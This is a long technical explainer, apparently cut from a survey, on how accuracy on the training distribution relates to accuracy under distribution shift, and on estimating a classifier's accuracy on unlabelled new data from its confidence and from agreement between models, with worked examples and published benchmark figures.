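| No added noise | Complete | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Complete | Negative |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker |

The networks in the last row stopped training early, had stronger penalties on their weights or were narrower. The spurious correlation alone did not reverse the line, since it was also present in the first row. Additional experiments suggest noise without a spurious correlation doesn't reverse it on these datasets either.

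The theory behind this concerns linear classifiers. To memorise a wrong label, a classifier has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. Each such feature may have a small weight, but a shift that moves many of them can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a classifier uses k irrelevant features with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ the spread of the shift in each feature, and C the largest positive score that the classifier gives on source data. If C is at most τγk, an input with a positive score becomes negative after the shift with probability at least

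1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

For example, suppose every irrelevant weight is 0.1 in size, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. At least 57% of positive predictions flip with 60 irrelevant features, and at least 99% flip with 100.

The formula also helps explain why more data may not improve OOD accuracy. With a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model can need more irrelevant features to memorise them. In a simulation with linear classifiers, adding noisy data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, more training data raised both accuracies together along a line.

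The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about the shift. Miller and colleagues assume that its direction is unrelated to the classifier, while Sanyal and colleagues assume that it pushes against the classifier's weights. Sanyal and colleagues argue that some misalignment is likely, but their bound is only strong when many features push the same way. A noise probability of 0.5 is also much higher than expected in a carefully labelled dataset. Their results are better evidence for a mechanism than for how often it operates. They do suggest not letting a model memorise labels known to be noisy, a precaution that needs no target labels.

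### Benchmarks that cannot expose a shortcut

A rising line could also mean that the benchmark is unsuitable for finding harmful shortcuts. Stanford HAI gives the example of models trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and a model learned to look for the tube. If patients at a second hospital also have tubes, the model will do well there too. Testing it there would not reveal that it misses untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

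Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold, so a strong rising line is a sign that they don't. They call a benchmark with such a line misspecified, because researchers use it to measure robustness to spurious correlations, which it doesn't test. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes the required shift as one where the spurious correlation reverses in the target data or becomes sufficiently weak relative to noise.

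In Colored MNIST, a small change from the source isn't enough to make relying on colour a disadvantage. The shape rule is 75% accurate, so colour would have to match the label in less than 75% of target images. If it matched in 80% of them instead of 10%, the colour rule would be five points less accurate than on the source, but the models that rely most on colour would still be the most accurate.

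Salaudeen and colleagues examined widely used datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed a rising line between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. This offers another explanation for ERM's strong results in DomainBed. If the target domains mostly preserve the useful shortcuts, removing them won't improve accuracy. They recommend choosing benchmarks without such a line and not averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide the few datasets that do test for shortcuts. They also suggest looking for natural events that break correlations, such as a pandemic.

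The argument needs a varied set of models, for the same reason that Teney and colleagues criticised earlier studies. Suppose colour indicates the correct label in 60% of target images, and every model in the comparison relies only on colour, though some detect it better than others. Their accuracies range from 50% to 85% on the source data and from 50% to 60% on the target data, so they form a rising line when plotted against each other. A model that used shape instead would score 75% on both, well above that line. The benchmark could expose the shortcut only if the comparison included a model that didn't use it.

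The absence of a line is also weaker evidence than its presence. Gaussian noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10, and random differences between training runs scattered the points on Camelyon17. A benchmark misspecified for testing shortcuts may still be a good guide if the new inputs differ from the source data in the same way as the benchmark's.

### How an average can hide a reversal

Even when a test set as a whole shows a rising line, part of it may show the opposite. Suppose the new inputs fall into two parts and two models have these accuracies:

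| | First part (70% of inputs) | Second part (30%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 30% | 68.5% |
| Model B | 65% | 50% | 60.5% |

Model A leads by 8 points overall but trails by 20 points on the second part. If the second part grew to more than half of the inputs, Model B would be more accurate overall. Someone who saw only the last column would have no reason to suspect this.

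If the parts were known in advance, as the groups are in Waterbirds, it would be enough to score each one separately. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called OODSelect that searches for such parts without any group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train N models on the source data, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings, and measure each model's ID accuracy. The study used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.
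2. Run every model on the d labelled target examples. Record the results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per example, where Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each example a weight s_j between 0 and 1. Model i's accuracy on the selection is Σⱼ Z_ij s_j / Σⱼ s_j.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(ID accuracy, selected accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ s_j)². The first term is the correlation across models after a probit transform, and the second keeps the size of the selection close to S.
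5. Use a random 60% of the models for step 4, another 20% to choose the best version of the selection, and the last 20% to measure the final correlation.

The last step matters because a search through tens of thousands of examples could easily find a subset that reverses the line by chance. Such a result would be unlikely to hold for models that were not used in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues repeated this for many subset sizes and reported the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The table gives that subset's size for each test set. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the models' rankings, so a few extreme models affect it less.

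| Test set | Largest reversed subset | Pearson, whole set | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
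| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

On more than three quarters of the X-rays, taken together, models with higher accuracy on in-distribution data tended to do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues write that the Spearman correlations do not change their conclusions, but those correlations are positive for hospital 5 and PACS. A few unusual models probably produce the reversal in those two cases.

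### What the controls rule out

Random subsets of the same sizes kept a strong positive correlation, so a smaller sample alone doesn't reverse the correlation. Choosing the target images least similar to the source images, according to CLIP, often gave positive correlations too. The search was also run on some families of network and its result tested on others, so that the selection couldn't depend on quirks of one family. For the X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

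Another control used the examples that the most models got wrong, to check whether OODSelect simply finds difficult pictures. The correlation on these was usually near zero, but many of the reported values are exactly zero, probably because almost every model failed on all of those examples. That would leave no variation to correlate, so the near-zero results are less informative than they seem. In larger selections of hard examples, the correlation was sometimes clearly negative, reaching −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays.

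Wrong target labels are another possible explanation. In a two-class task, a perfect model is marked wrong on every mislabelled example, while a model that guesses is marked right on half of them on average. A search for examples on which better models do worse would therefore tend to pick out mislabelled ones. Wrong labels can't account for most of a subset that covers 77% of the X-rays, but they could help make its correlation negative.

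The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A value of −0.9 could mean that accuracy on the subset falls by 30 points from the weakest model to the strongest, or by one point. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but a correlation of −0.46 across hundreds of models doesn't establish that the best one ranks last on that data.

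It is often hard to tell what the selected examples have in common. In Terra Incognita, the excluded pictures tend to show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden animals and infrared shots. In the patient records for the X-rays, 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole set had a label for certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, while the share of images with no finding was almost the same in both. The researchers also asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest, but the answers were too inconsistent to be useful.

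### Whether a correlation that holds on average is spurious

One objection, which Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, is that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps across the whole target set. On this view, model A in the example above has learned something useful on the new data, which makes it right more often overall even though it also causes the failures on the second part.

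Salaudeen and colleagues reply that average performance gives too narrow a view of the harm. In their example, a link between occupation and gender that is common in society will appear in both the training data and a test set collected from the real world. A model that relies on the link will do well on average, so the link will look harmless on the benchmark even though the model fails people who don't fit the pattern.

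The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. Someone who cares only about average accuracy, and expects the mix of inputs to stay the same, should choose model A. A hospital can't accept 30% accuracy on one group of patients just because the average is higher. The reply is most convincing when the subset is a recognisable group, or one that could become more common. A search with enough freedom to choose examples may find a subset on which almost any useful feature fails, but that alone would not make the feature harmful. For this reason, Salaudeen and colleagues' claim in the published abstract that the rising line "can be" an artefact of aggregation seems better supported than the preprint's "is often".

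The reversal did not appear in vision-language models such as CLIP, which the team tested without training them on the source data. Their ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples were strongly and positively correlated. The lowest correlation was 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that such models are robust. Neither the source nor the selected examples came from the models' known training data, so both may have been equally unfamiliar. Alternatively, the models may have seen all of the datasets, which are public.

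Mislabelled examples should lower the score of any accurate model, whatever its training data, but better vision-language models did better on the selected examples. Labelling mistakes are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the reversal in the other models. The result fits better with those models having learned something from the source data that misled them on these examples.

OODSelect doesn't work on unlabelled inputs, because every entry in Z requires a target label. It is a way to audit a benchmark, and the team has published its subsets so that others can report accuracy on them. A hospital could use the X-ray subset to compare models before choosing one, but it would need diagnoses for its own patients to find out which of them a model is likely to misdiagnose.

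## Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Even without diagnoses, a hospital can look at how confident its model is about its own X-rays. A typical classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible label, then converts the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities with the softmax function:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

A classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Models often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and several methods use this to estimate accuracy. No estimator can work for every kind of distribution shift, so each method must assume something about how confidence relates to accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs.

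### Average confidence and temperature scaling

The simplest method averages the model's confidence over n target inputs:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ)

The model's average confidence on the target inputs is a correct estimate of its accuracy if the model is calibrated on those inputs. Strictly, only average confidence and accuracy have to match, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel out underconfidence on others.

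If the clinic's model gives the correct probability of illness under the source distribution for patients with and without a cough, its average confidence at the second clinic is 77%, which gives an estimated error of 23%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift, but under label shift it is almost twice the true error of 12%.

Even covariate shift can break calibration. Suppose a model is 80% confident on both clear and blurred scans, but right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the blurred ones. If the source data has equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated there. At a hospital with only blurred scans, it is still 80% confident but only 65% accurate, although p(y∣x) hasn't changed.

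Many neural networks are overconfident even on source data. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/T)

A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. With two logits, 2 and 0, the confidence is 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels of held-out source examples most likely. Changing T doesn't change which logit is highest, so the model's predictions and accuracy stay the same.

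Temperature scaling can greatly improve accuracy estimates based on average confidence. Garg and colleagues found that it cut their mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, from 18.1 percentage points to 6.0 on natural shifts from ImageNet, and from 33.5 to 12.8 on the FMoW satellite images. But the temperature T depends only on source labels, so it can't correct overconfidence that appears only on the target.

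### Difference of confidences

One way to allow for overconfidence is to measure it on the source and assume that it stays the same. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, call this method difference of confidences (DoC). If A_S is the model's source accuracy, and C_S and C_T are its average confidence on the source and the target, then

estimated target accuracy = A_S − (C_S − C_T)

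For example, a model might have 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on the source, and 80% average confidence on the target. DoC then estimates a target accuracy of 75%, while average confidence alone gives 80%. The DoC estimate is correct if the model is also five points overconfident on the target. If temperature scaling has made average confidence on the source equal to source accuracy, the two methods give the same estimate.

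Guillory and colleagues tested both methods on 12 kinds of ImageNet network and six natural shifts, including video frames, sketches and the new photographs of ImageNet-V2. Assuming that accuracy stayed at its source level gave a mean absolute error of 23 points, compared with 9.2 for average confidence and 7.2 for DoC.

A regression reduced the error further, to 5.0 points. It fits a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence, using sets of artificially corrupted images with known labels. The line can capture a pattern such as accuracy usually falling by 1.5 points for every point of confidence lost, so overconfidence no longer has to stay constant. The method still requires overconfidence to grow in the same way on the new target as it did on the corrupted images.

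That assumption can fail. The Fréchet distance compares the mean and spread of a network's internal features on two datasets. Regressions on this distance did as well as DoC on unseen corruptions, both with an MAE of 3.9 points, but did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts. The DoC regression also didn't help with a network trained partly on heavily distorted images, perhaps because corrupted images affected that network's confidence in an unusual way.

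ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong, was harder still. The tested networks lost an average of 87 points of accuracy on it. The DoC regression's accuracy estimates were off by 38.9 points, and those from average confidence by 47.6. Fitting the regression to natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced its error to 29.3 points, still too large to be useful.

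### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts how many inputs fall below a confidence threshold. Let s(x) be a score that is high when the model is confident, such as the confidence itself. The method has two steps:

1. On labelled source data that the model has not trained on, choose t so that the share of inputs with s(x) < t equals the model's error rate.
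2. Estimate the target error as the share of target inputs with s(x) < t.

If a model gets 10% of source examples wrong, t is the confidence score that 10% of source examples fall below. If 25% of target inputs fall below t, the estimated target accuracy is 75%.

ATC doesn't need the confident inputs to be right and the others wrong. It misjudges some inputs in both directions, and its overall mistake is the difference between the two groups:

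true error − estimated error = P(wrong and s ≥ t) − P(right and s < t)

The choice of t makes these two probabilities equal on the source. ATC works on the target if they remain equal there, whether or not the model is calibrated.

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues point out in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC uses only the order of the scores, so their size doesn't matter. They prove that six common scores, including the highest probability and negative entropy (Σ pⱼ log pⱼ), rank inputs identically when there are two classes and therefore give identical estimates. With more classes, the estimates can differ. Maaz and colleagues judged the differences small on three text datasets and recommended the highest probability because it is the fastest to compute. But on banking questions from 11 classes, the MAE ranged from 5.3 to 12.3 points depending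 on the score.

Temperature scaling can affect ATC for the same reason. It never changes the order of inputs by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are three. An input with logits (4, 0, 0) gets 96.5% confidence and one with logits (3, 0, −10) gets 95.3%. At a temperature of 2, these become 78.7% and 81.7%, so the order reverses.

The table gives some of the MAEs that Garg and colleagues published in 2022 for temperature-scaled models, with negative entropy as ATC's score. In the disagreement column, the estimated error is the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks disagree. The last three rows come from BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and tests on subclasses absent from training. For example, a network might learn "dog" from golden retrievers and then be tested on huskies.

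| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Entity-13, new subclasses | 21.64 | 21.22 | 20.61 | 6.63 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
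| Nonliving-26, new subclasses | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC was a large improvement at the time. Its best result, an MAE of 0.80 points on natural shifts, is an average over only four kinds of target data (three versions of ImageNet-V2 and a set of sketches), so it is weak evidence about natural shifts in general. Temperature scaling reduced ATC's MAE from 2.06 to 0.80 on these shifts but raised it from 2.61 to 4.89 on the corruptions.

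On the new subclasses, ATC's MAE was between 6.6 and 18.3 points. That was still better than the alternatives, even when one of them had extra labels. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues fitted a DoC regression to labelled shifts of the familiar subclasses. This reduced its MAE on the new ones from 24.4 points to 13.3, while ATC reached 10.2 without a regression. (These figures come from a separate comparison, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

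### Why the threshold can survive a shift

A toy model in the same paper, adapted from Nagarajan and colleagues, illustrates ATC. The label is +1 or −1. A reliable feature r always has the same sign as the label, and its size is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.0. A spurious feature s is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 90% of source examples. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of r + 0.5s. Its confidence rises with the absolute value of this sum, so ATC can use that value as its score.

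When the spurious feature agrees with the label, the prediction is right and the score is at least 0.6. When it disagrees, the prediction is wrong if the reliable feature is smaller than 0.5. That happens in 0.4/0.9 = 44.4% of the disagreeing examples, so the source error is 10% × 44.4% = 4.4%.

ATC now needs a threshold with 4.4% of source scores below it, and t = 0.2 meets this condition. The table shows what happens to the examples where the spurious feature disagrees.

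| Size of reliable feature | Score | Prediction | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Wrong | Right |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Below 0.2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Below 0.2 | Right | Wrong |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Right | Right |

ATC gives the wrong result for the examples in the first and third rows. Both rows cover a range of 0.2, so they contain equal numbers of examples and the errors cancel out.

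In the target, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The disagreeing group now makes up 90% of examples, and the classifier still misclassifies 44.4% of them, so the true error is 40%. Scores also still fall below 0.2 for 44.4% of this group, so ATC correctly estimates 40%. If the temperature were set to make average confidence match accuracy on the source, average confidence and DoC would both estimate about 26%.

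The threshold still works because this is a subpopulation shift, which changes the sizes of the two groups but not the distribution of examples within them. Wrong predictions and low scores therefore increase together. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate approaches the true accuracy for any shift of this kind, as long as the classifier gives the reliable feature a positive weight.

Suppose the reliable feature also becomes weaker in the target, with sizes between 0.1 and 0.55, as might happen if a new scanner made tumours harder to see. The classifier is wrong whenever the size is below 0.5, and these cases now make up 0.4/0.45 = 88.9% of the disagreeing group, so the true error is 90% × 88.9% = 80%. Scores below 0.2 come from sizes between 0.3 and 0.55, or 55.6% of the group, so ATC estimates an error of 90% × 55.6% = 50%.

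The two kinds of mistake no longer cancel out. Wrong predictions with high scores make up 40% of all target examples, while right predictions with low scores make up only 10%, because most of the sizes that produced them no longer occur. ATC therefore underestimates the error by the difference, 30 percentage points. The change in scores might be detectable from unlabelled inputs, but ATC uses only the share of scores below the threshold.

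ATC also depends on having enough source examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label. If the feature agrees with the label in a share p of n source examples, and the classifier relies on it, the theorem limits ATC's error to √(ln(8/δ) / (n(1 − p))) with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples, p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 7.1 percentage points. The bound becomes useless as p approaches 1. When p = 1, the source error is zero and any threshold up to 0.6 fits the source data. On the target with 40% error, ATC's estimate could then be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on which of these thresholds is used.

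### Confidence optimal transport

A network that fails on new data often predicts a few classes far too frequently. None of the methods so far checks for this. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, found that average confidence estimated accuracy less well when the mix of predicted labels differed more from the mix of true labels. They call this difference pseudo-label shift. Measuring it requires target labels, so they assume the target has the same mix of true labels as the source.

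Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assigns a label to every target input. The assigned labels must occur in the source proportions, and the assignment has to fit the model's probabilities as well as possible:

estimated error = min (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − p_ℓ(i)(xᵢ))

Here ℓ(i) is the label assigned to input i, and the minimum is over all assignments with the right proportions. Without the constraint on proportions, every input would get its most probable label and the result would be the same as for average confidence. COT's estimated error is therefore at least as high as the estimate from average confidence.

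Suppose half the source pictures show cats and half show dogs. On 100 target pictures, the model predicts "cat" 80 times and "dog" 20 times, always with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. COT has to assign 50 pictures to each animal to match the source, so it treats 30 of the predicted cats as dogs. It counts each of those 30 as 0.9 of an error and each of the other 70 as 0.1, which gives an estimated error of (27 + 7)/100 = 34%. If the target has equal numbers of cats and dogs, at least 30 predictions must be wrong, so the true error can't be 10%. But if 80 of the pictures show cats, the model could be perfectly calibrated, with a true error of 10%, and COT would overestimate it by 24 points.

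COT relies less on calibration only because it makes a strong assumption about the labels. Poor calibration can still distort the individual transport costs, and a few very high costs can have a large effect on the average. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried COTT, which uses a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of source examples with a higher cost equals the source error rate. The share of target examples above the threshold is then the estimated target error rate.

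COTT did well on the BREEDS subclasses that had been difficult for ATC. Its MAE was 5.5 points on Entity-13, compared with 9.5 for ATC, and 10.5 on Nonliving-26, compared with 16.6. On natural ImageNet shifts the two were close, at 2.4 points for COTT and 2.6 for ATC. COTT did worse on CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, where its MAE was 4.7 points, compared with 2.3 for ATC and 1.5 for plain average confidence. It overestimated the error there, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a change in the mix of labels.

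### Confidence and dispersity

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studies the spread of predictions more generally. It compares 12 measures based on confidence, dispersity or both. A model has high dispersity if its predictions cover the classes evenly.

The most successful was the nuclear norm. Put the model's probabilities for n inputs and k classes into a matrix P with one row per input. The nuclear norm ‖P‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it extends in different directions. The score is

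‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) × n)

With 100 inputs and two classes, a model that assigns 50 inputs to each class with complete confidence scores 1 on the nuclear norm. If it assigns all 100 to one class, it scores 0.71, although its average confidence is still 100%. If it gives both classes 50% on every input, it scores 0.5. The score therefore falls when the model becomes unsure or when its predictions collapse onto one class.

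Deng and colleagues measured how closely each score followed true accuracy across many shifted image datasets, fitting a separate line for each network. The average R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for COT, 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. Much of the difference came from particular networks. On ImageNet-C, ATC's R² was 0.977 for DenseNet but 0.409 for ConvNeXt, though both are convolutional networks. The nuclear norm's R² for ConvNeXt was 0.967. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on a benchmark with more realistic, three-dimensional corruptions.

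These figures are not directly comparable with the MAEs above. Turning a nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate requires a line fitted to labelled shifted data, as with the DoC regression, because a norm of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% accuracy. R² also measures only how well a line fits, so ATC could have a high R² even if its estimates were consistently ten points too high.

The score alone, without the line, is enough to rank models on one target. Among 45 models for Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, the rank correlation between the nuclear norm and accuracy at the new hospital was 0.77, compared with 0.11 for ATC. On ImageNet-V2, ATC had the higher correlation, 0.99 compared with 0.94 for the nuclear norm.

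Dispersity is misleading when the true class distribution is uneven. In tests on unbalanced versions of ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable once the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common, while average confidence and DoC continued to track accuracy. Dispersity measures may therefore mislead an ecologist whose cameras mostly photograph one species, although Deng and colleagues suggest that they could work if the true mix of classes were known or estimated.

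### Learning where the model goes wrong

A single threshold treats all classes alike, but a model may be right more often about one class than another at the same confidence. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (*ALSA*, 2025) address this by learning which regions of logit space contain mistakes. They also argue that the softmax discards useful information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't reflect the average logit. In their Waterbirds example, however, mistakes on one class were concentrated at high average logits and mistakes on the other at low ones.

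ALSA places a set of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled source examples. Anchor j has a position aⱼ, a strength hⱼ that can be positive or negative, and a number vⱼ that sets how quickly its influence fades. The estimated probability that the model is right about an input with logits z is

sigmoid(Σⱼ hⱼ exp(−vⱼ² d(z, aⱼ)²))

where d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between z and aⱼ, and the sigmoid converts any number into a probability. ALSA learns all three parameters by predicting which source answers are right, then averages the probabilities over the target inputs. If an input is far from every anchor, it gets a probability of 1/k, the accuracy of guessing among k classes.

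This amounts to recalibrating the model separately in each region. It assumes that predictions with similar logits are equally likely to be right in the source and the target. Cosine distance also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, although doubling every logit changes the model's confidence.

The table compares MAEs on some of the vision and language datasets.

| Target data | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
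|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, objects from other image sources | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
| MNIST-M, digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Amazon reviews, changed subpopulation | 2.16 | 5.90 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |

ALSA's main advantage is that it avoided the very large errors of the older methods. It did worse than ATC on the corrupted images and on ImageNet-V2, where even DoC was more accurate. On a network of scientific papers that changed over time, its MAE averaged 1.3 points over four models, compared with 3.7 for DoC and 25.3 for ATC. These results suggest that whether ALSA or ATC is more accurate depends heavily on the shift.

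### Learning from other models

Regression estimators need labelled shifted data for each new model. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) proposes MetaEvaluator, which is meant to reduce this need by learning from models already tested. It uses meta-learning, training on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each task is to predict one model's accuracy.

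Its inputs describe how far the target is from the model's training data. They consist of three distances between the model's internal features on the two datasets. One is the Fréchet distance, another gives more weight to unusual examples, and the third compares the features along many different directions. A small network, g, turns these distances into an estimate:

estimated accuracy = g(distances, c)

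The vector c describes the model being tested. During training, MetaEvaluator alternates between adjusting c for each reference model and adjusting g for all of them together. For a new model, it keeps g fixed and adjusts only c, using the model's known accuracy on labelled reference datasets. It can then estimate the model's accuracy on an unlabelled target dataset.

Pham and colleagues built the reference data from about 2.5 million synthetic images and 3.4 million synthetic database questions. The images vary in lighting, materials, camera settings, background and other features. On five image networks not in the reference pool, MetaEvaluator had an MAE of 3.8 points, compared with 17.5 for ATC. For models that translate questions into database queries, the errors were 3.7 and 17.7 points. MetaEvaluator took one or two minutes per new model, while two methods that retrain for each model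 took about three hours.

The comparison with ATC exaggerates the benefit of meta-learning, because ATC uses only source labels while MetaEvaluator also uses labelled reference data. A fairer baseline averages the new model's accuracy on the most similar reference datasets, as measured by the same distances. Its MAE on images was 9.7 points, about six points higher than MetaEvaluator's.

MetaEvaluator doesn't require the model to be calibrated on the target, but it does assume that distance and accuracy are related there as they are on the reference data, most of which is synthetic here. That assumption is risky because Guillory and colleagues' Fréchet regressions, which were fitted to synthetic corruptions, worked on other corruptions but not on natural shifts. MetaEvaluator's more varied training data and two additional distances may help, but a hospital would still want to check its estimates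 on labelled scans from several real hospitals before relying on them at a new one.

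## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A hospital that can't label its new scans can still train a second network on its old data, run both networks on the new scans and count how often they agree. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement is a bad sign. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both networks could make the same mistake.

### The generalisation disagreement equality

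If two networks each get 10% of inputs wrong, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same input. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate, here 10%, and called this pattern the generalisation disagreement equality. They trained pairs of networks of the same design, changing only the random starting weights, the order of the training images or the images themselves. After training on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Pairs that also learned from separate images had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

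They prove that it holds on average if the networks are calibrated as a group. The group is every network that a training procedure could produce with different random seeds. For a given input and class, let q be the share of these networks that put the input in that class. The group is calibrated if, among all inputs with the same q for a class, a share q really belong to that class.

For example, if 80% of the networks label a patient as ill, two randomly chosen networks disagree about that patient with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the networks are calibrated as a group, 80% of such patients are ill, and a random network mislabels 20% of them. The other 20% are healthy, and a random network mislabels 80% of them. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If a fraction q of the networks label a patient as ill, the disagreement and error rates both equal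 2q(1 − q), so they match across all patients.

A shift can make the networks' error differ from their disagreement rate. Suppose 80% of the networks label each patient in a group at a new hospital as ill, but only 60% of the group are ill. The networks still disagree on these patients 32% of the time, but their error is now 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of the group's miscalibration. But measuring miscalibration on the target requires target labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse overall on CINIC-10. They also point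 out that a group's average disagreement equals the error expected if its vote shares were the true class probabilities. Disagreement is therefore closely related to average confidence, and it fails in a similar way when a shift makes models overconfident.

The equality does hold under some shifts. On PACS, it held approximately for pretrained networks except when the shift was from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. But in the tests by Garg and colleagues described earlier, disagreement differed from the true error by more than 20 points on new subclasses of familiar objects.

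Agreement can still rank models when calibration is poor. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of label-free estimators, reports much worse calibration on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions. Yet agreement ranked models more accurately on RxRx1, with a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.926 on ImageNet-R.

### Agreement on the line

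Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming that disagreement equals error. They studied hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 distribution shifts. When plotting the networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy gave a line, plotting target agreement against source agreement for pairs of networks gave a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can estimate the accuracy line without the target labels that Miller and colleagues needed to fit it.

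The method works as follows:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled held-out source data.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they give the same answer on source inputs and on target inputs.
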